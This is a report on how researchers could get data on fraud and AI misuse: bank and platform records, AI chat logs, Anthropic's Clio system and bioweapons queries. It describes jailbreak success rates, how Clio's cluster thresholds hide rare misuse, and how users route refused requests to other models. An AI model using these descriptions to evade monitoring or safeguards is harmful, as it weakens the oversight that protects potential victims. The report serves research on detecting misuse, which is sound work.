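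The federated model's false-alarm rate of about 1 in 14,000 may mean that the task was too easy. SWIFT inserted anomalies for a model to find, whereas real fraudsters try to make their payments look ordinary. The bank flags may also have been unusually helpful. *A Privacy-Preserving Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Financial Crime Detection* (2023) describes the accounts' status in this data as simple but important for deciding whether a payment was a crime. DrivenData warns that real banks may use different flags or interpret them differently. The benefit of adding bank data therefore depends partly on how informative SWIFT and its partners made the flags.

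Another way to create synthetic data is to simulate people. AMLSim, a program that Khan and colleagues also used, creates imaginary account holders who pay each other, and adds money-laundering patterns that its designers defined in advance. Alternatively, a company can train a generative model on real payments to produce similar ones. The generated payments copy real spending habits more closely than simulated ones do, but the model may reproduce details of an actual customer, and it can learn only from the fraud that the bank detected.

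The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, has supported the use of synthetic data against authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer persuades the victim to send money. The FCA and the Payment Systems Regulator held an event on this kind of fraud in 2022. The FCA also offers firms synthetic datasets through its Digital Sandbox, an online testing environment.

These scams are hard to simulate because the victim's bank sees a genuine customer logging in and making a payment. To recreate the motorbike scam, a designer would need a buyer with a plausible salary and spending history and a seller with a recently opened account. They would also have to decide how much the buyer pays and how quickly the seller moves the money on. But the simulation could include the advert, the messages and both bank accounts, which no real data holder could supply together. The labels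 would also be correct, even for victims who never report the scam.

But a simulation contains only the scams its designers have thought of. If the money in the simulation always leaves the seller's account within an hour, a model trained on this data may miss a gang that waits a week. A generative model has a similar weakness because it learns from past cases. Methods can change quickly, as they did at the scam centre in Myanmar, where AI software let one worker run dozens of fake profiles at once. Designers can add such a method to the data only after somebody has discovered it.

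A bank could check whether synthetic data are good enough by training one model on them and another on its real records, then testing both on later real payments. It could publish only the scores, so no customer's records would have to leave the bank. The competition instead used another synthetic dataset for its final evaluation.

Experience with other synthetic material is mixed. DSIT reports that large language models have reduced some online-safety firms' need for large collections of real data. But the organisers of a British government deepfake-detection competition, launched in May 2024, concluded that a dataset closer to real operational conditions would have helped, and later built one.

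### The Global Signal Exchange

Companies can also share clues to a fraud without sharing the customer records around it. The Global Signal Exchange is a non-profit clearing house for "signals", such as web addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and cryptocurrency wallets that scammers have used. GASA founded it with Google and Oxford Information Labs, and it opened in January 2025, according to GASA's *GSE*. In July 2025, Identity Week reported that it held over 320 million signals from 32 providers. By May 2026 it held more than a billion, according to New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* (2026).

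A few signals can expose a large network. The UK's National Crime Agency shared 87 email addresses and four web addresses, and Google used them to find nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 5,000 fake websites. *Global Signal Exchange flags fake FIFA domains early* (Salivio, 2026) gives more examples. Singapore's government technology agency contributed 180,000 signals linked to real cases and losses. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Meta removed more than 30,000 fraudulent items from Facebook and Instagram based on these signals alone. Microsoft has taken in 160 million signals for its fraud defences. A Meta manager said that a data-sharing agreement between two organisations normally takes two years, "during which the fraud continues".

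These results come from the exchange and its members, and they leave out false positives. For example, the exchange's data included all 12 fake football websites that the FBI later named in a warning before the 2026 World Cup. The exchange had searched for suspicious addresses using seven keyword patterns, but Salivio does not report how many legitimate sites also matched. Broad enough patterns would match every fake site, but also many legitimate fan pages. The number of signals also does not measure the amount of fraud, because one scammer can use thousands of addresses.

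Salivio and New Business describe the exchange's users as technology companies, payment firms and public agencies. Neither article mentions a way for academics to apply. New Business calls the exchange's data on internet domains "open", but presents the exchange's new search tool as a service for partners.

Even with access, a researcher could not follow a typical fraud from advert to loss. A list of web addresses may show that two scams used the same hosting company, but not how many people saw the advert, what the scammer wrote to them or how much they paid. The exchange was still discussing membership with several major banks in May 2026. Meta has also exchanged fraud signals with banks, retailers and telecoms companies since 2024 through its own programme, FIRE, according to Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence*.

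### What Meta's leaked documents revealed

Some of the most detailed figures on scam adverts came from leaked internal Meta documents. The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described the documents on 6 November 2025 in a story that appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

| Subject | Figure in Meta's documents |
|---|---|
| Adverts with clear signs of fraud shown to users | 15 billion a day |
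| Scam attempts without paid adverts, such as fake dating profiles | 22 billion a day |
| Yearly revenue from adverts with clear signs of fraud | About $7 billion |
| Projected 2024 revenue from adverts for scams and banned goods | About $16 billion, or 10.1% of the total |
| Successful US scams that involved Meta's platforms | One third |
| Valid user reports of scam messages that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected in 2023 | 96% of about 100,000 a week |

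Meta reported removing 159 million scam adverts in 2025, while a leaked figure puts users' views of such adverts at 15 billion a day. The two figures are compatible because one advert can appear on millions of screens. But the public figure doesn't measure how much fraud Meta misses.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. Meta had later found that the true share was lower, but Stone declined to give the new figure. He added that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over 18 months. The fall could mean that users saw fewer scams, or that they reported fewer of the ones they saw, as they might if Meta had rejected nearly all their earlier reports about scam messages.

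The documents also show that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If the systems' estimates were accurate, 90 out of every 100 advertisers rated at 90% would be fraudsters, and this rule would ban none of them. Meta instead charged higher prices to suspected advertisers who fell below the threshold. Stone said that this was meant to make them less competitive, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

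A high threshold protects honest businesses from bans, but Meta also considered its income. According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of that year. Stone replied that this was not a hard limit.

Such decisions would affect any dataset that Meta shared. A classifier trained on its list of banned advertisers would learn to treat the fraudsters below the threshold as honest. Other data holders may define fraud differently. When the police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. If the police and Meta trained a model together, they would give many of the same adverts opposite labels, and federated learning provides no way to decide which label is right.

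According to a second Reuters story, published in December 2025, adverts for scams and other banned content brought in about 19% of Meta's revenue from China in 2024. A special team reduced this share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The timing suggests that the team made a large difference, though Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies, which could explain part of the rise.

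Outsiders cannot check the 10.1% estimate, or Meta's claim that it was too high, without a revenue-weighted random sample of adverts. A vetted researcher could request such a sample for the EU.

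## Chat logs held by AI companies

Fraudsters who write their messages with an AI model may leave a record that no bank or social network has. A scam centre in Myanmar relied on software built on American models. If the company behind a model keeps the conversations, it can see scams being prepared, including attempts that never reached a victim.

Suppose a fraudster opens five ChatGPT accounts, asks for friendly opening messages to send to strangers, and later pastes in the strangers' replies for translation. OpenAI can store the fraudster's prompts and ChatGPT's responses, along with the time, the model version, any refusals, and whether the fraudster asked for another attempt. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, lists these items as well as account identifiers, device details and location. A classifier may flag some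 messages. If staff notice the same prompts in all five accounts, they can link the accounts and ban them.

| Record | In the example | What outsiders usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The opening messages and translations | A few extracts or descriptions, and chats that users donate |
| Classifier flags | Scores for each message | Totals, if the company publishes them |
| Links between accounts | The same prompts in five accounts | A description of the network |
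| Enforcement decisions | Five bans and any appeals | Totals for all bans and appeals |

Even the company may misread the conversation. Nicholas gives the example of a user who wants help with an email about an unpaid bill. The user may be a fraudster, or may just find it awkward to ask an acquaintance for money. The chat looks the same in both cases, and someone else holds the records of what happens after the email is sent.

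### Threat reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports that describe selected cases of misuse they have found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes scams whose operators used ChatGPT to write messages. One network, which OpenAI had already reported on in 2025, practised "pig butchering", in which a fraudster befriends a victim and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. The 2026 report reproduces one of the network's messages, a golf-themed reply to a stranger's post on Facebook.

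An outside researcher could check part of this by searching Facebook, where the reply appeared, for similar wording. They might find other accounts that used it, if Meta had not removed them. But the researcher could not confirm that ChatGPT wrote the reply or that the same people ran the earlier scam, because the evidence for both is in OpenAI's account records.

OpenAI suggests that scam messages written with AI "might be more engaging and less obviously non-native" than those in traditional scams. To test this, a researcher would have to compare how many people answered each kind of message and how many went on to pay. OpenAI's logs could supply the messages, but not a full record of the answers or any record of the payments.

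Fraudsters and propagandists also divide their work between AI companies. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI's page introducing its February report, says that one Chinese influence operator used more than one AI model. A researcher with all of OpenAI's logs would still have only part of that operation.

Threat reports help readers learn how criminals work, and other platforms can use the details to look for the same people on their services. But like Twitter's archive, the reports contain only what the company caught and chose to publish, so a report with four scams and one influence operation does not show that scams are four times as common as influence operations.

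### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic can describe far more conversations without showing them to anyone. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that uses Claude to sort chats into groups and describe each group. If a bakery owner asked Claude for a firm but polite email to a café that owed her money, Clio would process her chat in five steps.

1. **Extraction.** A Claude model reads the chat and summarises what the user wanted, leaving out private details. The summary might read "write an email requesting an overdue payment", without the names of the bakery or the café. Clio also records simple attributes, such as the language and the number of turns.
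2. **Clustering.** Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar lists. Clio then groups the lists with a standard method called k-means.
3. **Minimum size.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. **Description.** Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
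5. **Privacy audit.** Claude rates each description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that contain private information.

In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*, which can be many thousands. The computer places *k* centres among the lists of numbers, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats until the clusters settle. It is trying to minimise

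Σ ‖*x*ᵢ − *c*(*x*ᵢ)‖²,

where *x*ᵢ is the list for summary *i* and *c*(*x*ᵢ) is the nearest centre. In other words, it looks for clusters whose members are as alike as possible. Clio then arranges the clusters under broader headings so that analysts can browse them. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

They tested the system on invented chats whose topics they knew, and on real ones.

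| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 19,476 invented chats on 20 ordinary topics | 94% assigned to the right topic |
| 19,488 invented chats on 18 harmful topics | 84% assigned to the right topic |
| Summaries of 200 real chats, checked by people | 96% accurate |
| Real chats that could identify a person, small group or organisation | about 10% |
| Summaries of single chats that could do so | about 1.5% |
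| Cluster descriptions that could do so | none found |

The accuracy figure relevant to misuse research is 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid harmful subjects, which also made the invented chats worse, and partly to overlap between the topics. Real offenders' chats may be harder to classify than the invented ones, since many offenders disguise what they want.

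The last three rows come from a test on 5,000 conversations in which an AI auditor looked for private information. The auditor was right on 98% of the 1,237 examples Anthropic used to check it. The test is good evidence that Clio removes most private details, but it is weaker than the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy, which is hard to apply to written descriptions. The same kind of model writes the descriptions and audits them, so the auditor could miss the same clues the writing model missed.

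### Why Clio can miss rare misuse

The minimum cluster size protects users such as the baker, because a description of 500 payment requests reveals little about any one request, but it also hides rare misuse. Anthropic does not give its minimum in the main description of the system. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, uses 50 chats as an example.

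Suppose that 1 in 100,000 conversations is an attempt to blackmail a teenager. A sample of a million conversations would contain about ten. With a minimum cluster size of 50, Clio would delete a cluster containing only these ten, but it probably wouldn't form such a cluster in the first place. If it divided the million conversations into 10,000 clusters, the average cluster would have 100 members, and the ten might be grouped with 90 ordinary requests for help with messages to teenagers, under a title that describes only the ordinary requests.

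A larger sample would help, because the minimum is a fixed number, not a share of the total. Five million conversations would contain about 50 blackmail attempts and cost roughly $2,400 to process. But no sample is large enough to reveal one person who does something terrible once, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. One person who does it 200 times would also go undetected, because Clio requires a minimum number of accounts.

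Anthropic avoids part of this problem by using different settings when it looks for misuse itself.

| | Published summaries | Anthropic's safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Privacy audit of descriptions | Yes | No |
| Results traceable to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who sees the results | Anyone, if Anthropic publishes them | A small number of authorised staff |

Using its safety settings, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they formed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. A classifier that scores one chat at a time would very likely have missed this network. Outsiders have only Anthropic's short description of the case, so they cannot check whether the accounts were coordinated.

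Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its classifiers. It took 500,000 random conversations from two weeks in late 2024 and had a Claude model rate how concerning each one was. It then compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags, cluster by cluster. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The classifiers wrongly flagged many requests for help with job applications, as well as combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, they flagged only 60% of the conversations.

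This test includes chats that the classifiers had not flagged, which outside researchers need but cannot obtain. However, it only compares AI models with each other, because Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's rating as the correct answer. They had found that Claude's ratings agreed well with human judgement on 200 conversations, but any misuse that both Claude and the classifiers missed would not have counted as an error.

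Anthropic's published Clio results also exclude business customers and anyone who uses Claude through its API. Software that runs dozens of fake profiles would probably use the API and so be missing from the sample, though a fraudster using the chat window might be included.

A few months before Anthropic published Clio, Nicholas had recommended summaries of this kind and a second kind in which outside experts choose the questions. For instance, a fraud researcher could ask how many accounts had requested opening messages for strangers in the past month. With Clio, Anthropic chooses the questions, the dates and which clusters to publish. Nicholas warns that companies with this much control can turn such reports into marketing.

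### Logs that users give away

Researchers can get chats without going through the companies by asking users for them. WildChat offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, to people who agreed to donate their conversations. It collected about a million, which anyone can now study. This is one of the few sources in which outsiders can read both the attempt at misuse and the model's answer. Nicholas reports that when users in these chats tried a publicly available jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), it worked 70% of the time.

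WildChat also ran two automated filters over the text, and at least one of them rated about a tenth of users' messages as toxic. This figure does not measure misuse, because such filters look for abusive, sexual or violent language. They would flag an angry but harmless user and pass a polite message meant to defraud a pensioner.

The people in these collections also differ from ordinary users. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and found that a large share of the requests were for prompts to use with Midjourney, an image generator. They also ran it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a website where people compare models, and found many attempts to test the models' limits, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Neither pattern was as prominent among Claude's users. Somebody comparing two chatbots may type an outrageous request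 to see which one refuses, so a researcher who counted these requests would greatly overestimate how many people wanted the answer.

People can also donate their chats from a company's own service. In August 2024 ChatGPT let users download their conversations, but Nicholas reports that Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's chatbot and Grok did not. Alternatively, a researcher can build a browser extension that copies what a volunteer sees. Both methods have the advantage that participants consent, but they attract people with the interest and technical skill to take part.

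The bias in donated chats is much worse for misuse, because a fraudster has no reason to donate evidence of the fraud. Donated chats are more useful for studying harm to the donor. Someone who received dangerous medical advice, or who pasted a scammer's message into a chatbot to ask whether it was genuine, may be glad to share the conversation.

### ChatGPT's designation

Researchers may have a legal right to some of ChatGPT's data from January 2027. The European Commission designated the service as a very large search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026, and its notice, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, gives the January deadline for complying with the extra duties. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million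 users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how companies calculate them.

Vetted researchers will be able to apply for non-public data through the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, but there is a dispute about which data they can request. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions both with and without searching the web. Before the designation, PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had said its EU user figures cover only search.

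On a narrow reading, the law covers only the search function. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of a local election, where a request for the candidates' names should fall under the DSA but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The Commission made a similar division when it designated Snapchat in 2023, considering the social network and not the messaging service, according to an EU official quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations*.

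The broader reading relies on Article 34 of the DSA, which requires OpenAI to assess the risks from its service and any "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function among these systems. Vetted researchers may request data to study the risks covered by Article 34, so if the chat function can create those risks, they should be able to request data about chats too. The designation decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, so this argument remains possible.

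Search and chat are also hard to separate in practice. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) explains in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that users no longer have to choose a search mode, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to look something up. Suppose a fraudster asks which golf clubs publish their members' names, then requests a friendly message to one of the members. ChatGPT would probably search the web for the first request and write the message without searching. On the narrow reading, a researcher could study how the fraudster found a target but not what the fraudster planned to say, even though both requests were in the same conversation.

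The broader reading better fits how ChatGPT works, but chat logs could still fall outside Article 40 because, as Nicholas noted in 2024, a conversation with a chatbot might count as a private conversation service. OpenAI could argue that people expect the same confidentiality from a chatbot as from a messaging app. Researchers could reply that only one person is taking part, and that the other half of the conversation comes from the product whose risks they want to study. Coimisiún na Meán will have to choose between these positions when it decides on the first application for chat logs, and OpenAI may challenge its decision in court.

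Applicants are already interested in search engines with AI features. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in early September that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Later that month, Weller said regulators had not yet approved any applications under Article 40(4), so AlgorithmWatch may only have applied for access by then.

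The right to public data gives researchers little access to users' chats, which are private. But OpenAI will have to publish a database of its adverts, which it began showing in 31 markets a week before the designation. Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe the conversations in which they want to appear. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to make clear that OpenAI must disclose these hints, though OpenAI might argue that they describe conversations rather than groups of people. If the database included them, a researcher could check whether a seller of fake debt relief had asked to appear beside chats about unpaid bills.

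### Whether outsiders should read the chats

Nicholas argues that governments are regulating AI without knowing which harms are common. In 2024 researchers found that chatbots often gave wrong information about US elections, and Google soon stopped its chatbot, Gemini, from answering questions about any election. The block may have prevented a lot of misinformation, or it may mostly have stopped people from finding their polling station. People outside Google couldn't tell which, because they didn't know how many users had asked such questions or what those users had wanted.

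Chat logs could also reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. When children began eating laundry detergent capsules for videos on TikTok, journalists and health officials could see the videos and respond. If a chatbot gave thousands of people equally dangerous advice, each would see only their own conversation.

Nicholas therefore wants AI companies to experiment with direct access. Researchers could work in a controlled environment, receive data with added noise, or submit queries for the company to run on its logs. In August 2024 Nicholas knew of no AI company that shared usage data with outside researchers, so nobody had tested these methods on chatbots. Nicholas cites drug companies, which share clinical trial data, and electricity suppliers, which share consumption records. These examples are encouraging but mostly involve numbers. Chats are free text, and a person can be recognisable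 from the story they tell even after software has removed their name.

The privacy case against access is strong. People ask chatbots about illnesses, use them as therapists and have sexual conversations with them. Employees paste in confidential documents. According to Anthropic's figure, about 10% of chats could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. If users learned that strangers might read their conversations, some would stop asking questions whose answers could have helped them. Companies also have a commercial reason to object. Nicholas cites researchers who trained a competing model for $300 on 70,000 conversations that users had shared.

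Privacy is a less convincing reason to exclude researchers when a company already lets people read chats for its own purposes. Business Insider reported in August 2025 that contractors working on Meta's AI had read real conversations that included personal details such as names and phone numbers. Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations to test Clio. These readers work under the company's instructions and confidentiality rules, so their access does not show that wider access would be safe. But a vetted researcher in a secure enclave could work under rules at least as strict.

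How much a researcher needs to read depends on the question. Someone studying how fraudsters write can work with a few hundred flagged chats from banned accounts, but someone measuring how much fraud a classifier misses needs a random sample, which consists mostly of innocent people's chats. Researchers could reduce the intrusion by running their own classifier on the chats without seeing them, but a person would still have to read some of the chats to check whether that classifier was right.

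### Safe harbours for testing

Researchers who cannot see the logs can test how the models respond to harmful requests, but these tests look like real misuse. A researcher who asks a chatbot for 500 fraudulent messages breaks the company's rules, and an automated system may close the account before the study is finished. The company could also sue. To protect researchers, a company can offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish those who test in good faith and follow published conditions, such as reporting dangerous flaws to the company before making them public. A legislature can create the same protection by law, as Stanford researchers have proposed for tests involving child abuse imagery.

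A company's promise is easier to obtain than a law, but the company can withdraw it and is the one that decides who acted in good faith. The promise also does not protect a researcher from prosecution if a model produces something illegal.

Nicholas wants similar legal protection for researchers who collect donated chats, because Facebook has cited privacy to stop a comparable project. In 2021 it shut down the NYU Ad Observer, a browser extension through which volunteers shared the political adverts they saw. Facebook said the project broke its terms of service and conflicted with its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The Commission replied that the settlement did not prohibit the project and accused Facebook of using privacy as a pretext.

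Safe harbours would make it easier to find out what a model can do, but not what its users do. If people make *N* attempts at a certain kind of misuse and a share *s* of them succeed, the number of harmful answers is

*H* = *N* × *s*.

If 150 of 500 test prompts produce a usable scam message, a tester would estimate *s*, the success rate, at 30%. At that rate, the model would write about 30 such messages a month if people made 100 real attempts, and about 300,000 if they made a million. The test result is the same in both cases, and only the company's logs can show which number of attempts is closer to the real one.

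Even the estimate of *s* may be wrong for real users. An expert tester may know better jailbreaks than most fraudsters, but a fraudster who works at it every day may find some that the tester never tried. The tests can also distort the logs, because a company that cannot recognise a researcher's 500 prompts will count them as attempted fraud.

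## Bioweapons queries: who may see them

OpenAI's logs probably contain many requests for help with scams. Far fewer people seriously want help with a biological weapon, and a researcher might read a year of records without finding such a request. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, examines attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It identifies three technical barriers that currently make such attacks very unlikely, but leaves attacks by states and attacks with anthrax to separate analysis.

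Real attempts are so rare that nearly everyone a classifier flags is innocent, such as a curious student or a working scientist. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that a model's ability to guide legitimate laboratory experiments could also help someone recreate a biological threat.

The records can also contain dangerous information, and preparing them for research could make that information easier to use. Chatbots make mistakes, and a person without training often can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. If experts marked which answers were accurate, as they would for a study of how much the model helps, anyone who stole the dataset would know which answers to trust.

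Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared some conversations in which chatbots had answered questions about biological weapons, but withheld others he felt were too dangerous. Readers can understand the problem without the withheld chats, but a scientist who doubted Esvelt's assessment of those chats would need to see them.

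### Hundreds of ChatGPT users

The best-known figure on real bioweapons queries is still the "hundreds" of users reported in the Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation. The Journal's sources were current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, as well as policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. The public learned of the queries through these sources, almost a year after the first queries were made.

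The figure is hard to interpret. It counts users, not conversations, and OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. Someone who asks about a poison may threaten one person, while a contagious virus could threaten millions. The combined figure doesn't show how many users asked about such viruses, which matters most for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The period is also unclear. Pearl dates the queries to the summer of 2025, but The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says users asked "since last summer", which could mean a whole year.

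It is also unclear how OpenAI identified these users. Pearl writes that they were "detected or otherwise known" to be asking, and infers from the Journal's wording that they were members of the public rather than testers. If that inference is wrong, some of the hundreds of users may have been safety researchers.

Some of the answers gave instructions that a high-school student could follow. The law did not require OpenAI to report the users it banned. OpenAI replied that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and tests them before release. Its policy is to notify the police about credible dangers, which is consistent with the Journal's account if OpenAI judged that none of these users was a credible danger. Such a judgement may have been right in every case, but nobody outside the company can check it.

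The records are also relevant to how OpenAI rated the model's biological capability. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the reasoning version as having "High" biological capability, which brought extra safeguards. It described the rating as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers.

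Refusing to answer legitimate scientists hinders their work, so the executives' concern was reasonable. Outsiders can't judge from the Journal's figure whether OpenAI struck the right balance, because the figure doesn't show how many dangerous questions the model answered or how many harmless ones it refused.

OpenAI has since disclosed that it made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI did not break the figure down by subject, so the total may include no biological cases.

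### Telling intent from curiosity

Anthropic argues that users who openly talk about causing harm are usually unsophisticated, while skilled ones ask questions that look like ordinary science. The company's September 2026 report describes five cases of worrying biological research, including the grant application for work on the chikungunya virus. In each case, staff relied on information beyond the text of any single request.

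| Evidence | What it might reveal | Who has it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests over several weeks | A move from general questions to a plan | The AI company | Any research project develops this way |
| Reaction to a refusal | Persistence, or a switch to another model | Several AI companies | Scientists dislike losing time to a mistaken refusal |
| Identity and employer | Whether the user has a professional reason to ask | The employer, and the AI company if it checks | Military institutes also do defensive research |
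| Purchases and laboratory access | Whether the user could act on the answer | Suppliers and laboratories | Most supplies have many uses |
| Later events | Whether the user tried to cause harm | Police and intelligence agencies | An investigation may never have taken place |

How much a piece of evidence matters depends on how often innocent people behave the same way. In terms of odds,

odds of harmful intent after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | harmless).

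Suppose that one flagged user in 1,000 plans to cause harm. If 80% of such users hide their location and 20% of the others do, a hidden location quadruples the odds of harmful intent, but the probability is still only about 1 in 250. To estimate the 20%, a researcher would need the records of ordinary biologists as well as the suspicious cases.

In Anthropic's cases, hiding is even weaker evidence than this, because the users were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service and had to disguise their location to use Claude even for harmless research. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

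A researcher who was redesigning toxins with Claude's help told it to keep descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports for a national research programme. This might suggest a hidden purpose, but scientists also conceal details from rivals before they publish. The chats contained both the reports and the instruction to be vague, but finding out why the researcher wanted secrecy would require investigating the programme itself.

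A user may not know the purpose of their own research. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Even a complete record of such a scientist's thoughts would show no harmful intent.

Several people may also share one account. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to an account that a reseller was sharing among more than a dozen customers. These customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A researcher who treated the account as one user could mistake several people's harmless questions for one person's plan. Shared accounts could also affect the Journal's count of ChatGPT users.

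Experts can read the same evidence differently. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company did not know whether the scientists meant to turn the research into a weapon. But Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). A classifier trained on Weber's labels would treat these scientists as weapons developers, while Anthropic's description supports only the label "uncertain".

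### Who sees the records now

Company staff see more of these queries than anyone else. A risk report by Anthropic lists several layers of protection against chemical and biological misuse, including real-time classifiers, later monitoring and threat intelligence. After a request is blocked, staff can examine the account's other activity, as they did in the chikungunya case. They also decide what counts as dangerous. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), objects that companies are making such value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

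Outside experts see what AI companies choose to show them. The biology and terrorism experts in the Journal's report read actual exchanges with ChatGPT. Before publishing its September report, Anthropic gave it to Weber and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Reviewing a report is a much weaker check than reading the records, because a reviewer can judge whether the reported cases are alarming but not whether the company overlooked others or left out an innocent explanation.

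Governments receive selected findings. Anthropic shared its results in the chikungunya case with "government authorities", which it did not name. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They can write their own prompts for these tests. No public arrangement appears to let either institute search ordinary users' records, so their tests should not be mistaken for independent monitoring of misuse.

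AI companies also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named six member firms in testimony to the US Congress: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. It covers three kinds of information:

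- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* defines as attempts to gain unauthorised access to advanced models or to manipulate them. Firms may share information about the people responsible.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

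A user who asks a dangerous question from an ordinary account doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. The firm could share any jailbreak the user relied on and, if the model gave a useful answer, report what the model could do. But the published definitions don't clearly cover the user or the conversation. The firms may interpret the definitions more broadly, and they can exchange information outside the agreement, as Anthropic did when it told other AI companies about the chikungunya case.

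That case also shows why sharing between companies matters. The platform the virologists used sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could therefore have a record of the research but not the answer the scientists eventually received, while the competitor had the answer but might not know that another company had blocked the request. The Forum's agreement, under which sharing is voluntary, can help only if both companies belong to it, and none of the six members is a Chinese developer.

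The Forum's original mandate included civil society and government, but the agreement covers sharing between firms. Academics have no established way to apply for the records, through the Forum or from individual companies. The EU's designation of ChatGPT may create a route in 2027 if regulators decide that it covers private chats, but it would not extend to Claude or Gemini. Published summaries from a system like Clio would help little because their minimum group size removes the rare cases that matter here.

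### Experiments on ability

Researchers without these records have mostly studied what people can do with a model's help. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) breaks down the likelihood of misuse by asking whether a system could be used for a particular harm, how well it performs, and whether people actually use it that way. Outsiders can investigate the first two questions with experiments. The third requires evidence such as a company's monitoring records, journalism or incident databases, which is incomplete because people who misuse a system try to hide it.

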